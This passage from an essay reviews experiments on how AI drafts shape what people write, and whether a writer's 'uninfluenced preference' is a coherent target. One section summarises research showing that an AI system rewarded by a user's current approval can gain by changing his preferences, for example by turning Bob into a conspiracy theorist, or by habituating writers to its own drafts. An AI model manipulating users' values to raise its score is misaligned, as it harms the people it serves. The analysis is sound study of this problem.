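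The less extreme paragraphs also came across as less clear and less confident, and writers in the main study had liked AI making their writing clearer. So writers may have accepted the extremity to get the clarity. An assistant that learned only from which paragraphs people kept would drift back towards the more extreme versions, even though most writers object to AI making their writing more extreme.

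### The same abstract with a different label

How much people edit a text may also depend on who they think wrote it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 297 people with a background in computer science each edit three abstracts of other researchers' papers. Some received the published abstracts, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. In each group, only some participants learned the source. A panel of three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one, and participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted their version.

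| Abstract written by | Source disclosed? | Average edit distance in characters | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When participants didn't know the source of the abstracts, they changed the human ones more than the AI ones, even though the human abstracts came from papers at leading conferences. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and people generally made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. Participants with doctorates, however, changed the AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers are better at spotting the quirks of AI text, and that others mistake fluency for quality.

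Telling participants that a human had written the abstract reduced their editing by a fifth. The abstracts were the same, so this part of the edit distance depended on the label. Hazra and colleagues think people may hold back when they know they are correcting another person. Participants also edited less when told that an AI model had written the abstract, but this drop was smaller and could be chance. The drop was clear only among people who were willing to use AI themselves.

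A writer who leaves an AI draft alone may therefore be showing trust in AI or a liking for smooth prose, and only partly what she wants to say. Reviewers accepted similar proportions of abstracts from all four groups, but they were more likely to accept abstracts that participants had edited more, so leaving a text alone was not always the better choice. The experiment shows changes in the text and differences in effort, but it can't show a change in opinion, because participants were describing someone else's research and had no view of their own to express.

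### Writers who move away from the first draft

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, found that writers who keep working on a first AI text don't end up close to where they started, so that text doesn't simply fix what they go on to say. In their first trial, 200 people had up to five minutes to plan a short story without AI and then up to 20 minutes to write it. Half of them could use a chat assistant while writing, and 91% of those asked it for at least one complete story. In a second trial, 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera, again with or without an assistant.

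Across both trials, the AI models' first complete drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another in meaning and style than the texts people finally submitted. Many of the draft stories began with the narrator waking up somewhere. Writers made their texts more varied by editing them and by asking the assistant for something more specific.

By the time people submitted their stories, those written with AI varied in wording about as much as those written without it, but they were still more alike in narrative and style. Across both trials, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons of meaning and style.

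This counts against a simple anchoring account in which the first draft settles the content. It is compatible with the anchoring that Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed for prices, where people adjust in the right direction but stop too soon. But it doesn't establish that writers adjust this way, because Jo and Raghavan compared writers with one another, and a group's stories can become more varied without any writer getting closer to the story she would have written alone.

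How closely people followed the AI depended partly on their goal. Half the participants in each trial competed for a bonus for originality, and the rest could earn one for technical quality. Among people who wrote pitches with AI, the originality group produced more varied texts on six of seven measures. In that group's typical pitch, 67% of the text could be traced to the assistant, compared with 87% in the quality group. The stories showed a similar but weaker pattern that could be due to chance. A writer competing to be original has a reason to delete a phrase she likes if she suspects others will use it too, so her edits partly reflect the competition.

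People tended to keep either a lot of the AI text or very little. In the story trial, the stories of those who kept little were about as varied as stories written without AI. But these people chose how much to keep, and may have had firmer ideas from the start. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more. The assistant cut the average writing time from 20.6 minutes to 18.6. As with the abstracts, the trials show that AI changed the texts and saved some effort, but they provide no evidence about opinions.

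Everyone in the story trial had time to plan before seeing any AI text, which may have helped them move away from it. The economist Johan Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, argues that this order matters. He imagines a historian with two possible explanations for what she has found in an archive, one familiar and one unfamiliar. If she asks an AI model for a draft before putting the problem in her own words, it will probably return the familiar explanation. She will then compare the unfamiliar explanation with a finished text and drift towards the draft's framing, even though she is free to change every word.

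Fourie predicts that a scholar who starts from an AI draft will stop looking for alternatives sooner than she would think right on reflection, because replacing the draft takes immediate effort. He notes that some early stopping is sensible, because a good draft obtained without effort reduces the need to search. He recommends that authors write their own account first, then use AI for the language. His predictions come from economic models, and he says that nobody has tested them on scholars.

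The existing trials give his advice mixed support. Jo and Raghavan's writers planned first and then changed the AI drafts a lot. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments also listed their reasons and wrote a whole paragraph of their own first, but they accepted most AI paragraphs unchanged. The two groups had very different tasks and rewards, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the order matters. A direct test would be to show some writers the AI draft before they plan and others the same draft afterwards, and then ask both groups for their opinions as well as their texts.

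## How far personal style survives an AI draft

Preferences that don't depend on the draft are more plausible for style than for content. The writer of the email to Tom may never have wondered whether he deserves another week, but she has written thousands of emails and probably has a usual greeting, a usual length and a few words she uses without thinking. If these habits are strong enough, her edits should restore them whatever draft she starts from.

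### Marks of an author

The best evidence that people have stable writing habits comes from authorship attribution, where researchers try to work out who wrote an anonymous text by comparing it with texts by known writers. They often compare features that depend little on the topic, such as punctuation and how often small words like "of" and "but" appear.

Baumler and colleagues ran this kind of test on 162 texts that 81 people had written without AI. Each person's two texts had different purposes, such as an apology and a wedding speech. A program took one text and tried to find its author's other text among 81. It ranked the right text first 45% of the time and in the top eight 83% of the time. Random guessing would achieve about 1% and 10%.

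Even a single sentence carries some trace of its author. *IDIOLEX* (2026) tested a program on single Spanish sentences from a kind of text absent from the program's training data. The best version identified the author 38% of the time, compared with 28% for a standard language model trained for the same task.

These habits still vary with the occasion. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of the field, advises analysts to compare texts that roughly match in topic, genre and register (the kind of language that suits a situation). It also notes that linguists disagree about whether each person has an idiolect, a version of the language unique to them. Someone who signs every email "Kind regards" may do so out of personal habit or because they mostly write to clients.

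A program can identify a writer from a few stable habits, even if most of her style varies. If only one person in 81 writes "whilst" and avoids contractions, the program can recognise her even when her greetings and sentence lengths change from one text to the next. Successful attribution therefore shows that some of her habits persist, but not that she has a settled way of writing every part of an email.

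### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

In their main experiment, Baumler and colleagues tested whether people's writing habits return when they edit an AI draft. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and had each participant choose six of eight writing tasks, preferably ones where personal style mattered to them. The options included thank-you letters, letters of condolence and wedding vows.

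For each of the six tasks, participants first listed details to include. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. The researchers randomly chose which tasks came with a draft. Of 100 recruits, they kept the 81 who finished and edited at least one draft. This rule removed people who made no effort, but it would also have removed anyone who thought all four drafts already sounded like them.

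Baumler and colleagues measured style with LUAR, the program that had done best in their attribution test. LUAR turns each text into a list of numbers, and its developers trained it to give similar lists to texts by the same author even when the content differs. The more alike two lists are, the higher the similarity score, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives estimates for the tasks where participants rated personal style as very important, about four-fifths of the tasks with a draft.

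| Compared with | Draft before editing | Text after editing |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's unaided writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AI writing | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Editing moved participants' texts more towards their own style than towards other participants' styles, so people weren't just making the drafts sound generally human. But the edited texts were still closer to AI writing, and even to other people's edited texts, than to what the same person wrote unaided. Baumler and colleagues infer that the changes people make are individual, while the parts of the draft they leave alone are common to everyone.

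If each participant had a complete set of latent style preferences and edited until the text met them, the edited texts should have resembled their unaided writing more closely. The real gap may be smaller than measured, because two short texts can't capture a person's whole style and the edited texts were for different tasks. The participants also invented the details and knew nobody would receive the letters, so they may not have tried as hard as someone editing real wedding vows.

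How much participants cared about style seemed to matter. On tasks where they rated this below the top of the scale, editing reduced the similarity to AI writing by about 0.02, half as much as on the other tasks. Baumler and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that even more of the draft's style would survive in a routine email about a late report.

On average, participants rated their edited texts as more like them than the raw drafts, and as no less like them than the texts they had written alone. These ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). Participants may have overlooked traces of AI style, or noticed them without considering them important to their own voice.

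People sometimes notice a loss of style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI model however they liked. Those who had the model generate much of their essay were more likely to report that it was not in their voice. They chose to rely on the model, so they may have already differed from the others. They also had no instruction to make the essay sound like themselves, which may explain why they were less satisfied than Baumler and colleagues' participants.

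Most of Baumler and colleagues' participants wanted to keep editing AI drafts. They also became more willing to use AI for writing where their style mattered. Those who preferred to edit gave more weight to efficiency and to how reliably the model included their details, while those who preferred to write alone were more bothered by unoriginal drafts. The two groups gave similar weight to style. So the popularity of editing shows only that any remaining difference in style didn't put people off, not that they had recovered their style.

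### Habits that people may not want

Even a habit that returns in someone's edits may not be a preference. One of Baumler and colleagues' participants left out the space after all six commas in their unaided writing. In two lines they added to an AI draft, they again left out the space after two commas, and typed "anotjer" for "another". The addition raised the text's similarity to their unaided writing from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting the apparent mistakes lowered it to 0.70.

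The missing spaces are a good clue to who wrote the text, because they were rare among the other participants. But the writer may never have noticed them. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that someone might consider such a feature part of their style, and it would be easy to ask. Across the study, edits that made a text less grammatical (as judged by a language model) tended to make it more like the participant's unaided writing. An assistant optimized only for a high similarity score could therefore learn to reproduce a writer's mistakes.

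People may also dislike a habit they know about. The writer of the email to Tom learned stock phrases from her first employer, and PROSE could copy them from her unaided emails. If she dislikes them, leaving a draft's plainer wording alone would reveal her preference better than her unaided writing does.

When a writer puts a habit back into a draft, that is better evidence that she wants it, because she has to notice the draft's version and take the trouble to change it. One participant changed "behavior" to "behaviour" and "realize" to "realise" in an apology. Others changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help". These edits seem to reflect preferences that existed before the draft, although the same people might have edited a different draft differently.

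The words people left in are harder to interpret. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared at least 20 times in the AI texts but no more than once in the unaided ones. Participants had roughly 15 to 30 chances to remove each word and did so only twice. They may not have noticed the words.

Participants removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts. Many people associate em dashes with AI, so some participants may have removed them to avoid looking as if they had used it. Such edits would express a preference about what readers will think, and someone unaware of the association might have kept every dash.

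### Writers who come to sound alike

When people use the same AI model, its influence on their style should make their writing more alike. Baumler and colleagues found that edited AI drafts varied less in style from person to person than unaided texts did, but more than unedited ones.

The effect can also reduce differences between groups. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI, and the rest received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

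Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to score how similar the texts were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country. The researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unaided texts to see how far each group had moved. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' about twice as much as Americans' moved towards Indians', though both shifts were small.

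The emails are most like the email to Tom, because the task didn't call for mentioning national food or festivals. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 82.9% of the emails people wrote alone, but only 60% of those they wrote with suggestions. Indians wrote 36 of the 65 emails in the second group, so the program had lost most of its advantage over guessing "Indian" every time, which would have been right for 55%.

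These results don't show exactly how much of the change was in style, because the similarity scores and the program also respond to content, such as the reason for taking leave. Vocabulary range is a purer measure of style. Without AI, Indians used a smaller proportion of distinct words than Americans did, but the difference disappeared with AI suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that corrected grammar explains the convergence, because AI reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both groups.

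Indian participants changed or deleted suggestions in more of their texts than Americans did (63.5% compared with 59.4%), but an average of 53% of their finished text came from the AI model, compared with 42% for Americans. An assistant that counted edits would detect that Indian participants were less satisfied with the suggestions, but their finished texts would still be a poor guide to how they write alone. Some may have welcomed a wider vocabulary, especially in a second language. Others may have regretted losing details such as the regional style of a biryani, which Agarwal and colleagues found in unaided texts but not in AI-assisted ones. The researchers did not ask participants which version they preferred.

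Other experiments have found convergence without comparing countries. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that argumentative essays by different people were less diverse when written with an AI model trained to follow instructions.

The effect can be stronger when an AI model does the rewriting. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays in response to comments from a human expert. The students' own revisions, from 2021, were small and varied in direction. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, and even a request for minimal edits produced large shifts. The researchers mainly measured shifts in meaning, so the results don't directly measure lost style.

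*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that AI rewriting weakened traces of the author's native language in research abstracts. The effect was larger than the difference between abstracts from before and after language models became common. But one model rewrote every abstract in full, so the paper treats the result as an upper limit on the effect of researchers' selective AI use. These tests show how strongly a model can change a text when nobody edits the output, but a writer who edits a draft can restore some of her style.

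Translators were editing machine-written drafts long before AI email assistants existed. Translation companies often have people correct a machine translation because it is faster than translating from scratch. *Post-editese* (2019) compared corrected machine translations with translations made from scratch, using three collections of texts that covered five translation directions. Translations tend to be simpler and more uniform than texts originally written in the same language, and to keep traces of the source language. The corrected machine translations had these traits more strongly.

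This comparison is useful because both kinds of translation have to convey the same content, so they differ mostly in how they express it. It supports the view that a draft's style can survive editing by people who could have written the text themselves. But a translator usually tries to represent someone else's words faithfully, not to sound like herself, and may have no reason to remove an acceptable phrase.

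### What persists, feature by feature

An overall style score can hide a lot of variation between features. A writer might always restore her usual spelling but accept a draft of any length. Several medical studies report features separately, although doctors edit to meet professional standards as well as their own taste.

The length of an edited reply depends heavily on the length of the draft. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, had six cancer doctors answer simulated patient messages, first alone and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Editing brought the drafts only slightly closer to the length the doctors wrote on their own. But the doctors may have written short replies because they were used to having little time, and been happy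 to send longer ones they didn't have to type.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying the draft. For each of 100 hospital stays, the study used one summary by a physician and one by an AI model. Ten trainee doctors edited the summaries to meet a written standard of quality, without knowing who or what had produced each one. The AI summaries went from an average of 282 words to 237, and the physicians' from 226 to 207. Editing therefore reduced the gap from 56 words to 30, just over half its original size. Dana and Ella, from the earlier example, would have edited in roughly this way, leaving about half of any difference between drafts in the final texts.

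The trainees had only three minutes per summary and might have closed more of the gap with more time. The summaries also covered different things, so some of the remaining words may have been worth keeping. Still, summaries for the same patient ended up at different lengths despite the shared goal.

There is less evidence about greetings. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to real patient messages. In the study's examples, doctors kept the draft's pleasantries while changing the substance, although some doctors found the tone too nice. In one example, from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a doctor cut a draft from 103 words to 59 but kept its "Hello" and the start of its friendly first sentence. A few examples can't show how often this happens,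 or whether the doctors would have added pleasantries to a draft that lacked them.

People editing the same kind of text seem to adjust its formality in the same direction. Clinicians who use AI to draft notes from recorded appointments often make the wording more formal. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, one said that a note "shouldn't read like a transcript", and others replaced everyday expressions with medical terms. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found the same kind of change in the edits themselves. Baumler and colleagues' participants made personal letters less formal, and their edited texts contained five times as many contractions as the drafts.

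So people have some sense of how formal a medical note or a personal letter should be. But the clinicians corrected drafts that were too conversational, and the letter writers corrected drafts with few contractions. To find out whether a person has one preferred level of formality, researchers would have to give her some drafts that are too casual and some that are too formal, as with the emails to Tom, and none of these studies did that.

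The best evidence that personal style persists is for spelling, punctuation and a few individual words. People restored British spelling, reproduced their own comma habits and replaced particular words. But they also kept many words from the draft that they rarely used when writing alone, so the evidence doesn't show that word choice persists in general. It is also limited to comparisons between unaided writing and edits to one kind of AI draft. A stronger test would check whether someone who changes "assistance" to "help" also keeps "help" when the draft already contains it.

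No study seems to have tested whether writers edit AI drafts toward their own sentence rhythm, meaning how long their sentences are and how much the length varies. Baumler and colleagues saw some people simplify sentences, but did not give anyone drafts with different rhythms. Changing the rhythm usually means rebuilding sentences, which takes more work than replacing a word, so a writer might keep a rhythm she dislikes. Researchers could give the same person one draft in short sentences and another in long ones, and see whether her edits make their rhythms more alike.

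## Whether an uninfluenced preference is a coherent target

Many of the experiments on content and style measure the effect of an AI draft by comparing what people write with it to what they write alone. An assistant could use the same comparison to correct for its draft's influence. If a casual draft makes the email to Tom less formal, the assistant could estimate that effect, subtract it, and aim for the email the writer would have wanted had she seen no draft.

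Aiming for a writer's uninfluenced preference assumes two claims. The first is the causal claim that, without a draft, she would have written or wanted a certain email. The second is the normative claim that this email is what she truly wants, so the assistant ought to aim for it. The causal claim can be true even if the normative one is false.

### What she would have written

The causal question has an answer once someone specifies what happens instead of the draft. Suppose the assistant is down, and the writer has an empty message and ten minutes. She types the kind of stiff email she learned to write from her first employer, an 8. On any one occasion she either sees a draft or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. But researchers can estimate the average difference by choosing at random which tasks come with a draft, as Baumler and colleagues did. With enough similar emails they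 could do this for a single writer, though what she writes would still vary from one email to the next.

It is harder to establish what she would have *wanted*, because somebody has to ask her. If they ask her to choose between finished emails, she has to read them first, and they may influence her much as a draft would. If they give her a slider for formality, its starting position may influence her. If they ask for a number from 0 to 10, she may never have thought about emails in that way. The three methods may give different answers.

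It also matters how long she has gone without drafts. If she has used the assistant for two years, the emails she writes alone may contain phrases she picked up from it, so they may not show what she would write today if she had never used an AI assistant. Nobody can observe that, and a company could only approximate it from her old emails or from colleagues who never used the assistant.

### A blank page also shapes the email

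The normative claim depends on a reason to give the no-draft email special standing. Many things shape an email that starts from a blank page, which undermines the usual reason, that nothing interfered with it. The writer produces an 8 at her desk. On her phone between meetings, she would type "Tom, can you send the report?", about a 4. She would write a 3 if she were replying beneath a message from Tom that begins "Hiya", and a 9 if she used her department's old template for overdue documents. She would have written all four without an AI draft, so the absence of a draft doesn't tell us which of them shows what she wants.

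What people write also depends on their skill and time. Someone writing in her second language may send a blunt email because she doesn't know a softer phrase, and someone with two minutes may send a long one because she has no time to shorten it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss two experiments that raise the same difficulty. In one, the median value of a coffee mug was $7.12 for students who had just received it and $3.12 for students choosing between it and money. We can't tell from these figures whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In the other, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even for the same delivery time. Having everyone choose at the same time of day wouldn't have made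 those choices the workers' true ones.

Developers could agree on a standard condition for writing without an AI draft, such as ten minutes at a desk with no earlier messages in view. This would make measurements comparable, but it wouldn't show that the email a writer writes at her desk is a better guide to what she wants than the one she sends from her phone.

A writer can also learn from a draft. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Is anything holding the report up?" On her own, she would have alternated between scolding Tom and grovelling, but this question lets her press him without accusing him. She is glad to have it and uses it again in emails she writes alone. An assistant that aimed for the email she would have written without a draft would remove the sentence, because it came from the draft.

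One fix is to keep what the writer learned from the draft and remove only what swayed her, but someone then has to decide which of the draft's effects are lessons and which are distortions. Economists have argued over a similar problem for years.

### Subtracting the draft's effect

Economists traditionally judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Experiments like the one with the mugs make this difficult, because people's choices vary with things that seem irrelevant to their interests. Many behavioural economists treat such variation as error and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

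Their main example comes from *Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A cafeteria customer, whom Infante and colleagues call Joe, picks cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is there. Purifying his preference means asking what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. So Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that these facts don't settle which is better for him overall. If so, he makes no mistake in reasoning if he, like Joe, takes whichever is at the front.

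If we insist that a rational person must rank the cake and the fruit regardless of the display, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. We would have no way of discovering that ranking, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats people as if each contained an inner rational agent, with preferences that don't depend on context, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They object that the method needs such an agent and no psychological theory supplies one, though they don't accuse economists of literally believing in it. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices by how the display directs his attention, and labelling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Infante and colleagues also doubt that the inner agent can be identified, as some economists might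 propose, with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. They argue that slow thinking seems to have evolved to support fast thinking, so we shouldn't assume that it can produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

Three economists proposed a statistical version of the method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey, but they conflict. The economists would fit a model that includes terms for known biases, set those terms to their unbiased values, and infer what the patient "really" prefers.

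An assistant could do the same with edits. The writer turns a draft at 2 into an email at 3, and a draft at 8 into an email at 7. A gap of six points between the drafts leaves a gap of four between the emails, so the draft's share of the result is 4/6, or ⅔. If the email is a weighted average of the draft and an underlying ideal θ, the casual draft gives

3 = ⅓θ + ⅔ × 2

and so θ = 5. The formal draft gives the same answer, since 7 = ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 8.

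If the weighted average is the right model, 5 is the level at which she would leave a draft alone, but at her desk with no draft she would write at an 8. The levels differ because setting the draft's pull to zero in the model only removes the draft's influence. When she actually writes without a draft, the blank page and her first employer's stock phrases influence her instead.

Whether she wants a 5 depends on why the draft influenced her. If, like Dana, she stopped editing to save effort, she still wants a 5 even though she sends the 3, and the subtraction recovers her actual preference. If, like Ella, she changed her ideal as she read, she wants the 3 she sent. We can then call the 5 her true preference only if the change was a mistake, and it is hard to say what the mistake was, since she knew how the words would sound and she knew Tom. Infante and colleagues similarly object that the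 statistical method corrects people's choices between gambles as if they had misjudged the odds, even when they have just read the correct odds.

Some effects of a draft are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when a confusing tariff leads them to pay more for the same energy. Likewise, if the draft gives the wrong due date and the writer doesn't notice, we can correct the date without any theory of an inner agent, because there is a fact about when the report was due. But no such fact makes 5 the correct level of formality for this email.

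Infante and colleagues see a modest use for these calculations, which they call regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment by region may have to assign every job seeker one home, although some people have two and others have none. She makes a somewhat arbitrary choice so that the data fit her model, without claiming to have discovered where anyone really lives. Similarly, an assistant has to write its next draft at some level of formality, and it could use the 5 for that. The company would be claiming too much, though, if it told the writer that the 5 is her authentic voice.

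### Settled preferences and Hausman's reply

Hausman replied in 2016 that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without assuming an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered two of his suggestions in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016).

One proposal was to run experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object by pointing to preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Choosing and pricing both seem like fair ways to ask, and we have no way to tell which reveals the true preference. The same problem arises when we ask a writer to edit an email, choose one or write one from scratch.

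Hausman also suggested using what else we know about Joe. If Joe is generally concerned about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health apparently matters more to him than sweets. Infante and colleagues respond with a Joe who also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which situation brings out his true self may not help, since his answer could also depend on the situation.

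This is an objection to Hausman only if people resemble the second Joe, and surely some resemble the first. If the writer has regretted every over-familiar email she sent in the past ten years, even the ones that got results, that is good evidence that she prefers more formality. But if she regrets a casual email when she thinks about the auditors and a stiff one when she has lunch with Tom, her regrets aren't good evidence that she prefers either style.

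In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, the philosopher Tyler DesRoches develops the case of the first Joe by arguing that some preferences rest on a value commitment, meaning something a person cares about, feels strongly about over time and endorses on reflection. If Joe is committed to his health in this sense, his choice of cake conflicts with a standard of his own that exists outside the cafeteria. DesRoches doesn't claim that every choice involves such a commitment.

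A writer could have a commitment of this kind to plain English, perhaps because a relative once misunderstood a hospital letter. If she leaves "at your earliest convenience" in a draft, she has fallen short of her own standard, and an assistant that removed the phrase would be helping her. DesRoches also describes how people keep their commitments. Joe could drink a litre of water before lunch to dull his cravings, or decide on fruit beforehand and stick to it. Similarly, the writer could turn the assistant off for letters that matter, or decide on a plain style before she reads the draft.

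Hausman has since changed his position. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's approach does commit them to an inner rational agent, and that people often construct their preferences when they choose. But he thinks construction has limits. A long-standing vegetarian won't order a steak, although the menu's font might change which unfamiliar vegetarian dish she picks. Some employees have a settled view about joining a pension plan, and the default doesn't affect them. Others form a view on the spot and might be equally content whichever way the default steered them.

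Experienced writers probably also have some settled preferences and others that they form as they choose. The writer's hatred of "ping" is settled, like the vegetarian's refusal of steak, but her level of formality on a given day may be more like the choice among unfamiliar dishes. The editing experiments are loosely consistent with this, since people restored their usual spelling but left much of the AI style in place.

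An uninfluenced preference is a coherent target if the preference is settled. But a writer with a settled preference wants the same thing with any draft or none, so defining that preference doesn't require imagining a blank page. The only difficulty is finding it when the effort of editing hides it, as with Dana. Removing the draft changes what she wants only if the draft had changed her preference, and that is when there is least reason to treat the no-draft preference as her true one.

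Hausman now justifies nudges by appealing to widely accepted generalisations rather than hidden preferences. Two examples are that fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse and that good health benefits most people. Such generalisations could support an assistant that always reminds people to include a deadline. They offer little help with tone, because there is no comparable agreement that a tone rated 5 is better for people than one rated 3.

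### A baseline as a guard against manipulation

Another argument for the no-draft condition is based on autonomy. In a paper that Infante and colleagues discuss, Hausman and Welch define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and choices. They think rational persuasion respects this control and exploiting flaws in someone's decision-making reduces it. A draft that gives the writer a reason to be gentle with Tom would then be acceptable, but one that influences her only because she can't be bothered to change it would not. Infante and colleagues object that this account again relies on an inner agent, since real people's choices always depend partly on psychological forces that aren't reasons.

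The argument does not need an inner agent if it focuses on who controls the influence. The writer's first employer shaped her style but gains nothing from the email she sends today, while the company behind the assistant has an interest in it. If the company rewards the assistant when she makes only small edits, the assistant can succeed either by learning what she likes or by getting her used to what it already produces.

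*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how this incentive arises. In its mathematical framework, an AI system's actions can change how a person evaluates outcomes. In one example, Bob initially wants an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose Bob's opinion at each moment determines the system's score. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time after that. Over more than two steps, it scores highest by converting him, because the converted Bob's approval counts toward its score.

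Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive, which is the appeal of an uninfluenced baseline. But Carroll and colleagues show that this baseline can also cause what they call lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and prevent him from changing. In another example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start, even if he would later have come to question them. An assistant that used the emails the writer wrote before she had any drafts as its target would keep her at an 8, stock phrases included, although she might have been glad to drop them.

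Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics doesn't identify which state is the natural one. Replacing the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with piano lessons would make the influence seem good for him without changing any of the numbers. They compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for and find flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many settings the system can only do nothing. Their examples are deliberately simple and none involves writing, but the dilemma applies to writing assistants too, because an assistant that must never influence a writer can't show her a draft.

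The no-draft condition is more useful for detecting influence than for deciding what the assistant should write. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote about social media without an assistant had presumably already taken opinions from friends and newspapers. To serve as a comparison, this group only needs to be free of the assistant's influence. We can object to a secretly biased assistant shifting its users' opinions without regarding the unassisted group's opinions as authentic.

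Comparing several drafts can't fully replace this check. If every draft from a company's model is slightly too friendly, writers who receive different drafts may all drift in the same direction. Comparing these writers with one another won't reveal the drift, but comparing them with a group that received no drafts would. That comparison can't show whether the drift is bad, because a useful new phrase and a manipulative one would both appear as differences. Someone still has to look at what changed and ask how the draft changed it.

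### Testing the target on the email to Tom

The target is best defined for unaided writing. Once we specify that the writer is at a desk with ten minutes and a blank page, there is a fact about which email she would write, and it is an 8. But that email is a weak guide to what the assistant should offer, because much of it comes from habit and she prefers the 3 when she sees both.

When the writer chooses between finished emails, the answer depends on whether her choice is stable. Suppose she picks the 3 over the 7 whichever draft she has edited, and still picks it when an experimenter shows her the two emails without any editing beforehand. We then have good reason to say that she prefers the 3 and that the draft she started from didn't produce the preference. This is the most favourable case for an uninfluenced preference, although it covers only those two emails.

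If instead she picks whichever email came from the draft she has just edited, the experimenter can still find out which one she picks when she hasn't edited a draft first. Suppose she then picks the 7, but only when it is on the left. The causal question has an answer for each arrangement of the screen, but there is no fact about which email she prefers apart from all arrangements, because nothing in her choices or her reasons favours either.

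Later endorsement raises a different problem. She sent the 3, and the next morning she wished she had written a 5. Without a draft, she would have sent the 8. Tom might have replied within the hour, sounding hurt, and she might have wished for a 4. Both judgements are considered, but they are about different emails with different consequences. To ask what she would have thought of the 3 without a draft, we have to explain how she came to have a 3 to judge. If a colleague wrote it for her, the colleague's email is also a draft. We can specify all of this and get an answer, but that answer won't automatically outrank her actual wish for a 5.

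The answer also varies within a single email. Her dislike of "ping" shows in what she writes, chooses and later endorses, so all three senses agree. The offer to give Tom another week is at the other extreme. Without a draft she wouldn't have made the offer, but only because it wouldn't have occurred to her, not because she was against it. If she had no view about the extra week before she read the draft, and nothing else she cared about settled the matter, the assistant has no uninfluenced preference to recover.

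## Targets based on choices: fewer edits and agreement across drafts

An assistant's designers could choose a target they can observe in what the writer does, such as how little she edits, or which email she chooses no matter which draft she starts from. The assistant then doesn't have to work out what she would have wanted without a draft.

### Fewer edits as the whole goal

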